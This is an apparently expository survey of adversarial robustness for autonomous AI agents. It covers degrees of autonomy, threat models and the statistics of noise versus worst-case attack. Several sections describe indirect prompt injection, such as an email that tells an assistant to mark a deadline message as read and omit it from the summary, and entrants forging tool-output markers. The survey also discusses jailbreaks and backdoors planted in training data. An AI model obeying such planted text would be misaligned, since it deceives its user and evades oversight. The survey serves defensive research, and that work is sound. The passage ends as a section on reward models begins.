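# Adversarial robustness as a condition for autonomous AI: what it requires and how it is measured

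## What it means for an autonomous system to withstand an adversary

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Research began with spam filters and image classifiers, where a failure usually meant a wrong label. Failures can do more harm in an AI agent, where a language model (a program trained to continue text) chooses actions such as sending email, editing files or buying things, often with no person checking each step. Anyone who can influence what the agent reads may therefore be able to affect its actions.

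Suppose a user asks an email assistant to look for anything urgent. One of the messages it retrieves looks like marketing but contains an attacker's instructions to mark a certain email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the summary looks normal and the user misses the deadline. The attacker has only sent an email, without breaking into the account. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this scenario, which they constructed for a public competition in attacking agents.

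### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides it into five levels according to the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and a consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs permission for something risky, and an observer, at the highest level, can do little more than watch.

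On this account, developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has little autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised, but an attacker who took it over would gain almost nothing. The harm an attack can do depends on the agent's tools as well as its autonomy.

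*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale that is easier to apply to the email case because it grades systems by what they are allowed to do. A system at level A0 only observes. At A1 it can analyse and recommend, at A2 it can take a consequential action once a human (or an equivalent external check) has approved it, at A3 it acts alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents. An assistant at A2 that treated marking an email as read as consequential would have to ask first, and a user asked about an email headed "contract deadline" would probably notice. But the assistant could still leave the email out of a summary, which requires no approval and is possible even at A1. Reducing autonomy limits what an attacker can make the assistant do, but the user still depends on what the assistant reports.

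Who approves an agent's actions also matters. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI, and an approving program that reads the same planted message may be manipulated by it too.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget

No system withstands every conceivable attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker without constraints could alter the numbers stored inside the model. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which in their paper specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, the claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort as a separate item, which is useful because two attackers with the same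 access can differ enormously in how long they can keep trying.

In the email case, the attacker has the narrow goal of getting the assistant to take one particular action and conceal it from the user. The attacker also has narrow access, controlling only part of the text of one message. But entrants in the competition could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text was inserted, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real sender would have to find out details such as the deadline email's identifier, so Dziemian and colleagues call their setting more permissive than typical real-world conditions.

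Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works, because designs leak. Researchers distinguish between a "white-box" attacker, who has complete knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters, and a "black-box" attacker, who can only send inputs and see the outputs.

An attacker's budget is the computing power and number of tries available. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that GCG, a well-known automated attack, uses 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each step, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string of only 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They deliberately assume an attacker with a large budget because they care more about whether a defence works at all than about how much effort it takes to break. A stranger writing to someone's email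 assistant will not get that many tries at it, but can rehearse elsewhere. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe attackers who build a substitute model, perfect an attack on it and then use that attack against the real target.

Changing any of these assumptions changes what a test result means. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against directly comparing attack success rates across threat models or across attackers' objectives.

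### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions a stop sign that a vision system takes for a speed limit sign. Carlini and colleagues give the usual formal definition, in which an altered version x′ of a natural input x is a valid adversarial example if the model misclassifies x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a measure of distance and ε is small. With one common choice of D, the attacker may change every pixel of an image, but none by more than ε. The bound is meant to keep the right answer the same, so that a person would still see a stop sign. Most attacks on agents through text have no such bound, and a marketing email, for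 example, can contain whatever its sender likes.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to break its developer's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical method, in which the user sets up a hypothetical scene where the chatbot has no restrictions.

Prompt injection overrides the instructions a model is supposed to follow. In the direct form, the attacker types the overriding text into the application. Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) mentions a person who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling them a car for $1. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read while working for somebody else, as in the email case. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives another example,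 in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV ordering the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate for interview.

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" have no settled usage. Nasr and colleagues classify attacks by whose intent they defeat. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, and in a prompt injection a bad actor works against the user. The dealership's customer fits neither description very well, because the customer is both the user and the attacker, and the victim is a business. Indirect prompt injection is the most troublesome form for autonomous agents, because the user has done nothing wrong and has no particular reason to be suspicious.

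These attacks are older than language models. Biggio and Roli trace the field to work in 2004 showing that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a spam filter while keeping it readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) gave a systematic method for finding inputs that evade a trained classifier. The field gained wide attention in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes imperceptible to people could make deep networks misidentify objects. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text hidden from the user on a web page could steer the chatbot when it read the page.

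### Why language models are open to injection

A similar problem occurs in conventional software. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, for example in the name field, and a badly written site runs them. The remedy is a parameterised query, which passes the contents of the field to the database separately from the SQL code, so that the database cannot interpret them as a command.

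Language models have no equivalent. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the retrieved emails into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C writes that the model makes no distinction between data and instructions and that "there is only ever 'next token'". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, likewise said at a trade conference in 2026 that there is still no reliable way to enforce different privileges for the developer's text, the user's text and text that the agent has fetched.

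Developers try to supply the missing boundary by putting markers around untrusted text and training models to give real instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like one. But attackers can write markers too. Some entrants in the competition forged the end of the tool's output, followed by a new message from the user agreeing to the action they wanted. Training makes models less likely to comply with injected instructions, but it doesn't rule out compliance. David C concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

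This argument seems strong against a guarantee but much weaker against improvement, because it doesn't rule out a model learning to ignore planted instructions almost every time. Better markers would not solve a further problem, however. Ordinary emails are full of requests, such as "please confirm by Friday", and a useful assistant has to take some of them seriously. It has to judge which ones its user would want it to act on, and it can judge wrongly.

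### What "precondition" can mean

The claim that robustness is a precondition for autonomy has at least three meanings, and people who seem to disagree about the evidence may be using different ones.

On the absolute reading, an agent may act alone only if no attack within the threat model succeeds. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Testing cannot fully meet this standard, since a search that finds no attack may have been too weak to find one.

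On the graded reading, an agent needs more resistance as its autonomy and the stakes rise. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts organisations' in-house agents into risk tiers, adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for more rigorous governance controls at the higher ones. It refers to controls in general, and resistance to attack would be one of them. Under a graded condition, someone must also decide how much resistance is enough. Vassilev and colleagues decline to do so because they hold that tolerable risk depends on the application.

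The condition can also apply to the whole system, which includes the model and the permissions, filters and approvals around it. David C recommends such safeguards and repeats a rule of thumb from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have its privileges reduced to that person's. A stranger cannot mark someone else's email as read, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could not do so either. The false summary would still mislead the user unless the mail program also showed a plain list of unread messages, produced without the model.

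A hypothetical assistant that obeys one planted message in a thousand fails the absolute condition. It might pass a graded condition for sorting newsletters but fail it for paying invoices. Whether it meets the whole-system condition depends mostly on what it can do when it obeys. The readings can also be combined, and an absolute guarantee is easier to achieve for the whole system than for the model alone. For example, an email cannot cause a system to move money if none of the system's components can do so.

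Robustness is a necessary condition for autonomous AI, but not a sufficient one. Carlini and colleagues treat it as a measure of progress separate from performance, and a fully robust system can still perform badly. An assistant that ignored all email would resist every planted message but be useless, and one that recognized every attack might still get the date of a deadline wrong. Robustness also does not make a system's instructions good. If a company instructs a robust agent to mislead customers, outsiders cannot stop the agent from doing so.

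Robustness may not be necessary in every case. The unsupervised calculator agent has plenty of autonomy, but it is hard to see why it should have to pass a demanding robustness test if no hostile party can reach its inputs or would gain by doing so. The condition matters most when an agent reads material from strangers and can do something they would want.

There are three views in the debate over what to require. The first is that the agent itself must resist attack before anyone gives it autonomy. The second is that some attacks will succeed whatever the developers do, so the surrounding system must contain them. The third is that attack is one risk among several, which a deployer should weigh against ordinary errors, the cost of protection and the value of the agent's work.

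## Why reliability under random noise does not show resistance to attack

Holders of all three views need to know how an agent behaves when someone is trying to make it fail. Ordinary reliability tests give only weak evidence of this. A developer can run an email assistant on thousands of messages with typing errors, missing attachments and server timeouts, then count the failures, but a low count is good evidence only that the assistant copes with accidents. Researchers have worked out roughly how weak the evidence about attacks is for image classifiers, where the mathematics is manageable.

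### Average loss and worst-case loss

The loss L(x + δ) measures how badly a system does on an input x after a disturbance δ is added. Reliability under random noise depends on the average loss, E[L(x + δ)], with δ drawn at random from some distribution, whereas resistance to attack depends on the worst-case loss, max L(x + δ), over every δ that the threat model allows. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the error rate, but the worst-case loss is 1 if any permitted disturbance causes an error, however rarely that disturbance would come up by chance.

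Random testing estimates the average well but can miss the worst case. If a share m of disturbances causes errors, n independent random tests all miss them with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Suppose one version in a billion of a certain message makes the email assistant misbehave. A tester who tried a million random versions would find no failures 99.9% of the time. With 95% confidence, n tests without a failure show only that the error rate is below about 3/n. For a million tests, that bound is three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate.

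An attacker can search directly for a message that makes the model fail, rather than sampling at random. They can do this by watching how the model responds, or by computing from its parameters which changes push it towards a mistake. If they find a failure that random noise would cause only once in a billion messages, they can send the message that triggers it to every user of the assistant. In the competition on attacking agents, Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that worked across several target behaviours and model families.

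Resistance to attack does imply reliability under random noise, but only for noise that stays within the set of disturbances the system resists. If no disturbance in that set causes an error, a random disturbance from it cannot cause one either.

### Random directions in image space

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label, and the borders between them are its decision boundaries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 dimensions, one for each colour value. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change moves the image straight towards the nearest boundary.

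Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the shortest move that changes an image's label with the distance the image must move in a random direction before its label changes. If the boundary between labels is flat or nearly flat, the random distance is about √d times as long, where d is the number of dimensions. For a 224 by 224 RGB image, √d is about 388.

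In a space with a large number of dimensions d, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction. A random step of length t therefore typically brings the image only about t/√d closer to the boundary. The step has to be about r√d long to bring the image a distance r closer.

The proof first covers linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. It extends to curved boundaries, provided the boundary between each relevant pair of classes bends very little relative to the image's distance from it. The constants are loose for a single random direction, so √d gives the scale of the gap, not an exact ratio. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same scaling for other kinds of random noise. For linear classifiers, it assumes that the weights are random.

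Fawzi and colleagues also considered attackers with partial control, who can choose any disturbance within k random dimensions. The gap then shrinks to √(d/k). An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a disturbance only 10 times the minimum, compared with 388 times for random noise, so limited access already gives much of the advantage. They tested this part of the theory most thoroughly. On four networks and three sets of images, with 1,000 images for each network, the average disturbance was within 10% of the prediction for every k they tried, down to 1% of the dimensions. For a single random direction, they give the theorem and an illustration in which a network labels a cauliflower an artichoke only when the noise is clearly visible.

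Fawzi and colleagues call the √d factor a "blessing of dimensionality", and it is one when the concern is camera noise, because a classifier can tolerate a lot of noise even when its images lie very close to a boundary. But for the same reason, testers learn very little about how close the boundaries are from seeing a classifier tolerate noise.

### From an error rate to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, approached the gap from the tester's side. They began with the error rate that a tester observes in noise and worked out how near an error must be. Their noise is Gaussian, which means that every colour value shifts by an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation s. If a linear model gets a share m of the noisy copies of an image wrong, the distance from the clean image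 to the nearest error is exactly

distance = −s × Φ⁻¹(m),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a share m of the curve to its left, and it is negative when m is below one half. The formula follows from the flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is itself a one-dimensional bell curve with standard deviation s. An error rate of 1% therefore puts the boundary 2.33 standard deviations away.

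For the 224 by 224 image, with colour values from 0 to 1, noise of size s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the typical length of the noise is s√d, or about 39. The nearest error is about 0.23 away (0.1 × 2.33), roughly 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. If an attacker spread a change of length 0.23 evenly over the image, each colour value would move by about 0.0006, which is far too little to see. Such a change can make the model misclassify the image even though the model correctly classifies 99% of the visibly grainy copies.

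The number of dimensions affects the length of the noise but not the distance to the error. Ford and colleagues work the same example for the small images in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 dimensions. The noise is typically 5.54 long there, and the error is still 0.23 away. In three dimensions, the noise would typically be 0.17 long, which is shorter than the distance to the error.

Lower error rates buy surprisingly little distance. These are the formula's values for a linear model at s = 0.1, with the number of error-free random tests that would confirm each rate at 95% confidence:

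| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | about 300 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | about 3 billion |
| 8 in 10²⁴ | 1.00 | about 4 × 10²³ |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten million, from one in a hundred to one in a billion, increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.60. A distance of 1 is still a faint change for an image of this size, and a tester running a billion images a second would need more than ten million years to confirm the corresponding error rate. Networks of the time had far higher error rates. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of size 0.15 classified only 77.5% of new images correctly in the same noise.

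Real networks are not linear, so the formula need not give the clean image's distance to the nearest error. For every model, though, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(m) of an error, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The clean image could in principle be much farther from one. For example, a model could be right about everything within a distance of roughly 39 from the clean image and wrong about everything beyond it, with the cut-off set so that 1% of noisy copies fall outside. The clean image would then be roughly 39 away from any error, although nearly all the noisy copies would be less than half a unit from one.

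Ford and colleagues tested whether actual networks resemble this invented model or the linear one. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs), they found the noise level at which the classifier got each image wrong 1% of the time, and searched for the nearest error with an attack that follows the model's gradients. Most results fell close to the linear prediction. The largest departure came from a network trained on adversarial examples, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

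In one example, random noise with s = 0.08 made a network label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. That rate predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the search accepted any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024. The distances found by search are upper limits, because a better search might find closer errors.

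### How the two kinds of robustness are linked

Ford and colleagues argue that noise errors and adversarial examples are one problem, as the formula suggests. Both depend on the set of inputs that a model gets wrong. The error rate in noise is the share of noisy copies that land in this set, while resistance to small attacks depends on the distance from the clean image to the nearest point in the set. Moving the whole set farther from the clean images should improve both. In their experiments, training on adversarial examples reduced errors in noise, and training on noise gave some protection against attack.

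The link makes noise a useful and easy check on claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences in Gaussian noise, including one that compresses an image before classifying it. Other researchers had already shown that these defences did not stop attackers, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. Testing in noise takes far less skill than mounting a good attack, so the developers could have used it to spot the problem early. But a good score in noise would not have shown that the defences worked.

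The link between robustness to noise and resistance to attack does not always hold. In Gaussian noise, a handwritten-digit recognition network trained to resist small changes was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Such a network can learn to round every pixel towards black or white, which protects it only against small disturbances. This counts against the paper's stronger claim that models will not withstand the worst case until they are perfect in the average case.

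Gaussian noise is only one kind of accidental corruption. In 2018 Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow, fog and low contrast, at five levels of severity each. When Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise, its average accuracy on the corruptions they could test rose from 45.0% to 52.6%, but its accuracy in fog fell from 60.0% to 54.0%. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples cut accuracy at the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. This training protects only against small changes to an image, and fog and low contrast make larger ones.

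The noise-trained network was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise when the testers added it in memory, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published files, which hold similar images in compressed form. A person can hardly see the difference, and nobody had chosen the compression to cause errors. A score for reliability under noise describes only the noise in the test, and may not hold even for other accidental noise that looks much the same.

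### Accidents and planted instructions

For an agent, a tool call that times out or a misspelt request is noise, because neither depends on what the agent will do with it. An attacker, however, chooses a planted instruction for what the agent will do with it. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) finds that changes such as replacing spaces with tabs have only minor effects on performance, and treats different harmless changes to a prompt as largely interchangeable sources of noise. Planted instructions are not interchangeable, because their effect depends on what they tell the agent to do. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) criticises older tests for language models because they vary spelling and phrasing but leave the intended task unchanged.

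Recent tests show that accidents alone still cause agents many problems. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. It disturbed one thing at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work or the tool descriptions. Each disturbance removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant or introduced a mistake. The 12 combinations produced 300 disturbed runs per model on each benchmark. One language model wrote the changes, and another checked that the task was still solvable.

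Every model scored lower with the disturbances. On APEX-Agents, which has tasks from banking, consulting and law, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0. On Toolathlon, where agents work with ordinary software, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped only from 85.5 to 80.6 on APEX-Agents, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the best score there without disturbances, dropped from 88.0 to 47.0. Comparisons between individual models are rough because each benchmark had only 25 tasks and each model ran each version once. The scores are closer to an average case than to a worst case because nobody selected the disturbances for the damage they did, although they were not strictly random either.

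How the agents failed matters more for security than the averages do. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed version of a task after succeeding at the original. The agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong in 27 of the runs, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that someone or something had altered its inputs. In 13 runs, its first mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work.

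Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, also found silent failures when they tested five agents with 12 types of tool fault. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77, and the failures were mostly agents confidently using wrong tool output, not crashes. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents given only part of the data they requested made up an answer in up to 38% of cases, whereas agents whose requests were refused outright tended to admit failure. An agent that accepts a stale or partial figure without checking it will probably accept a forged one too. Poor performance under faults therefore suggests vulnerability to attack, much as it did for the image defences.

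A high score under random faults does not show that an agent can resist attack. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, injecting tool faults with a probability of 0.2. It measured fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1, though many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. An agent that recovered from every timeout but obeyed every instruction planted by an attacker could also score 1, because the test contained no planted instructions. The paper states explicitly that it did not evaluate attacks.

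Retries can fix accidental failures but do little against an attacker. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, retrying raised the weakest agent's success rate on timeouts from as little as 30% to 100%, because a second call usually has a fresh chance of getting through. With out-of-date data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever remedy they applied. A planted email is like out-of-date data in this respect, because the attacker's text will still be there however many times the assistant fetches the message.

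Some tests fall between random noise and attack. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tunes a noise generator to do as much damage as possible to one reference agent while keeping the task solvable, then uses the same generator on every agent. This is harsher than random noise, but the generator is not adjusted to the agent under test, as it would be in an adaptive attack. It is also not tuned to make the agent take any particular action, such as hiding an email.

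The word "robustness" can obscure the difference between random faults and attacks. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) defines it to include adversarial inputs along with missing information, tool failures and delays. A deployer may well want all of these, but a single average over them could hide a complete failure against attack behind good results on timeouts. Rabanser and colleagues avoid a similar problem by keeping safety violations out of their overall average, so that good behaviour 99% of the time cannot hide catastrophic behaviour in the remaining 1%. They also want reliability requirements to rise with autonomy, a graded condition like the one for resistance to attack.

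### Where the geometry stops applying

The image results depend on a space in which every disturbance has a length and noise spreads evenly in all directions. Text has no natural measure of how large a disturbance is. Adding the word "not" changes very few characters but can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the instruction's meaning.

In one analysis, Xu and colleagues sorted changes to an agent's tools by size. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description, the smallest kind of edit, lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points. Removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points, and adding a fake one by 4.3. The groups were small and covered different tasks, so the exact figures mean little. The likely explanation for the pattern is that a missing tool is easy to notice, while a tool with a false description still runs and produces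 no error message.

The limit on how much an attack can change an image also keeps the right answer the same, whereas changing a text may change the right answer. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark that attacks models through both text and images, checks whether the original answer is still correct, and these checks ruled out many attacks that had seemed successful. There is also no standard way to generate random text, so an error rate on "random" emails depends on which emails the tester thought to include.

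Researchers have applied some of the geometry to language models. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random, meaning-preserving changes to prompts and strengthens certificates (mathematical guarantees) that measure the distance to a decision boundary. Such results may help when users phrase the same request differently, but they do not cover a planted instruction, which is not random and changes the prompt's meaning.

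The factors of 388 and 167 apply only to images, and nobody can say how many times closer an injection is than a typing error. The problem with sampling remains for text, because it arises whenever an attacker can choose freely from a set of possible inputs.

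## The view that an agent must itself resist attack before it is given autonomy

Some researchers argue that an agent should have to resist attack before anyone lets it act alone. Autonomy removes the person who would catch a bad action, and useful agents have to read content that strangers can write. Attackers deliberately search for inputs that make an agent fail. Because developers run many copies of each model, an attack that works on one copy may work on all of them. These researchers conclude that an agent that cannot resist attack will end up acting for an attacker, perhaps in thousands of places at once.

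Carlini predicts in an article from the University of Edinburgh that developers will not be able to deploy models as widely as they would like if it is trivial to make the models do bad things. This is a practical version of the argument above, which is about whether developers should deploy such models. However, developers have deployed many agents without solving the problem.

### The missing supervisor

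Giving an agent autonomy almost by definition removes a human check on its actions, but this matters only if the check worked. People who approve hundreds of actions a day start approving them without reading, and an attacker can exploit this habit with a flood of requests or a harmless-looking summary. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, recommend that people verify agents' outputs before they affect real-world systems. They also warn that a very capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it, and that checking becomes infeasible when agents act often enough.

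If human approval is that weak, removing it reduces security less than the argument's proponents suppose. But this barely strengthens the case for autonomy, because it suggests that the supervised agent needed to resist attack too.

An attacker may be able to cut a military system off from its human supervisor. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, describes how jamming and other obstacles can cut communication links for seconds or hours. It recommends that engineers specify cautious fallback behaviour in advance for these gaps in human control, with control returning to the operator once the link is restored. Designers who plan for close supervision therefore have to assume that the machine will sometimes operate without it, possibly at a time the enemy chooses.

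### What strangers can write

How much hostile text an agent reads depends heavily on its job. An email assistant has to read mail from anyone, while an agent that reconciles a company's own accounts may never read text written by a stranger. Tomašev and colleagues propose confining agents that trade with one another to a controlled market, where they would get outside data through vetted gateways instead of browsing the open web. But the market is valuable only because it can affect the real world, and every channel to the outside is a risk. Attackers could also plant text in the databases that agents inside the market share.

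An attacker may also have written some of an agent's training data, so closing off its live inputs does not remove every opportunity for attack. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes backdoors, hidden faults that an attacker plants during training and triggers later. In the paper's example, a face-recognition system works normally until somebody wears a particular piece of jewellery, and then it lets that person into the building.

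Of the four claims, designers can most easily make this one false for an agent with a narrow job, but they cannot do so for an assistant whose purpose is to deal with strangers.

### The search for failures

Sofia and colleagues apply the point about search to certification. Engineers usually certify a component after testing it in normal conditions and some unusual ones, but an adversary can look for the conditions the tests left out, for example by using decoys or feeding false signals to a sensor. They write that a certification argument based only on best-case testing "will not hold once an adversary is assumed present".

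Testers can also search for failures. OpenSBT, an open-source tool that fortiss maintains, automatically looks for driving scenarios in which an emergency-braking system fails. Sofia and colleagues suggest applying the same method to a drone's navigation system to find the jamming or false signals that do the most damage. They describe this as an untested transfer from civilian work.

Developers can also make attacks harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues think it may be practical to defend a system that outsiders can only query, if its owner limits the number of queries. The limit helps little if attackers can develop their attacks on another copy of the same model.

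### One weakness in every copy

Suppose 10,000 people each use an email assistant, and a planted message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling any given assistant. If the assistants differ enough that their weaknesses are independent, a message sent to all of them fools about ten. If they are identical copies, the message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling all 10,000 and otherwise fools none, so the average is still ten.

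The averages differ once the attacker can test messages in advance. Someone who tries messages on an assistant of their own will need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to find one that works. That message would still fool only about ten of 10,000 unrelated assistants, but if the targets were all copies of the attacker's assistant, it would fool all 10,000, a thousand times as many as an untested message would on average.

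Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes. Copies of a model share its parameters, but they run with different instructions, tools and mail, and most choose their words partly at random, so a message may work on one occasion and fail on the next. Different models can also share weaknesses. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, Gleave and colleagues (2023) describe an attack they developed against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The same attack, unchanged, won about 3% of games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. That rate is low, but higher than human professionals achieve. A Go player on the team needed only a few games to adapt the strategy and beat Leela Zero frequently. Using models from several suppliers would make an attacker's work harder, but by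 less than the calculation for independent assistants suggests.

Weaknesses can also spread from one model to others built on it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers increasingly build on a single upstream model, so a backdoor in that model could spread to every model derived from it.

Tomašev and colleagues mostly treat copying a model as an advantage, because instances of the same base model may coordinate easily and are less likely to be misaligned with one another. But their safety proposal relies on several layers of defence whose failures are largely uncorrelated. If an agent and the program that screens its messages use the same base model, the same message might get past both.

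Copying helps defenders in one respect, because a developer who finds a weakness can repair every copy with a single update, far more quickly than a company could retrain 10,000 employees. But the developer has to notice the attack first, and an attack like the one that hides a deadline email is designed to go unnoticed.

The claim about search is the most important of the four. If failures came only by chance, an assistant that misbehaved on one message in a billion would probably be safe enough to leave unsupervised, no matter how many copies were running or who wrote to them. Copying matters so much because it lets an attacker reuse the results of a search.

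Even if all four claims are true, they do not quite establish that an agent must itself resist attack before it is given autonomy. They imply that someone will eventually get an agent to attempt something harmful, but a system of permissions might stop the attempt with no person watching. The argument therefore also needs the claim that such safeguards are not enough. That claim is easiest to defend for harms that permissions do not prevent, like the false email summary.

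### Certificates and duties

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose something close to a literal precondition. They think general AI may first emerge from a network of specialised agents, and they want such agents to meet baseline safety requirements as "a prerequisite for market entry", including a minimum standard of robustness against adversarial inputs. Agents would need this robustness because in the market they would be dealing with other agents that might be hostile, rather than with a user they could trust.

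An agent that met the common standard would receive a formally verifiable certificate. It would have to renew the certificate periodically as tests improved, and perhaps also after testers found a vulnerability and the agent's developer fixed it. Only requests from certified agents would lead to actions in high-stakes areas. The certificates are also meant to keep careful agents competitive. Safety checks use computing power and time, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers would pay more for a certified agent.

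"Formally verifiable" is a very demanding standard. The formal certificates produced so far for image classifiers cover only changes below a fixed size. Gleave and colleagues cite DensePure, a leading method in 2022, which could guarantee the right label for 77.8% of ImageNet images against very small changes. The figure fell to 54.6% for changes three times as large, which people still could not see. By comparison, the best classifiers without such guarantees labelled 91.0% of unaltered images correctly. A planted email has no comparable size limit, so it is unclear what a formal certificate for an email assistant would guarantee. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

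A certificate for passing attack tests would be more feasible, but it would show only that those testers had failed to break the system. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety solutions must hold up over time as well as pass expert testing. Their example is Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

Renewal deals with part of this problem, since a new attack can make a certificate out of date even if the agent has not changed. But agents also change. Sofia and colleagues expect military AI models to need updates within days or hours, so they propose incremental certification, in which a change to one module reopens only the parts of the safety case that depend on it. This suits software with clear internal boundaries. Hendrycks and colleagues note that machine learning models lack them, and retraining a model to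 fix one behaviour may alter its resistance to attack elsewhere.

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents, one of which sets a looser requirement. This principle, adversarial resilience, is the capacity of an agentic system to withstand, detect and recover from attack. Model developers must attack the model before they release it. Agent developers should keep testing the whole agent as its capabilities change, including its use of tools and its interactions with other agents. Deployers should test the tools and connections they have added, for instance by simulating a tool that an attacker has taken over.

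This division makes sense because a model's developer cannot know which mailboxes or payment systems a customer will connect to it. But when several parties share a duty, each can assume that another has covered a weakness. The principle is also less strict about the agent itself than an entry test is. Recovery is needed only after an attack has at least partly succeeded, so a system could satisfy the principle with an agent that attackers sometimes fool, as long as something else detects and undoes the damage.

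### Attack without an attacker

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, make a version of the argument that involves no human attacker and is based on how developers train agents. Nobody can write a complete formula for a good answer, so developers collect people's judgements of many answers and train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

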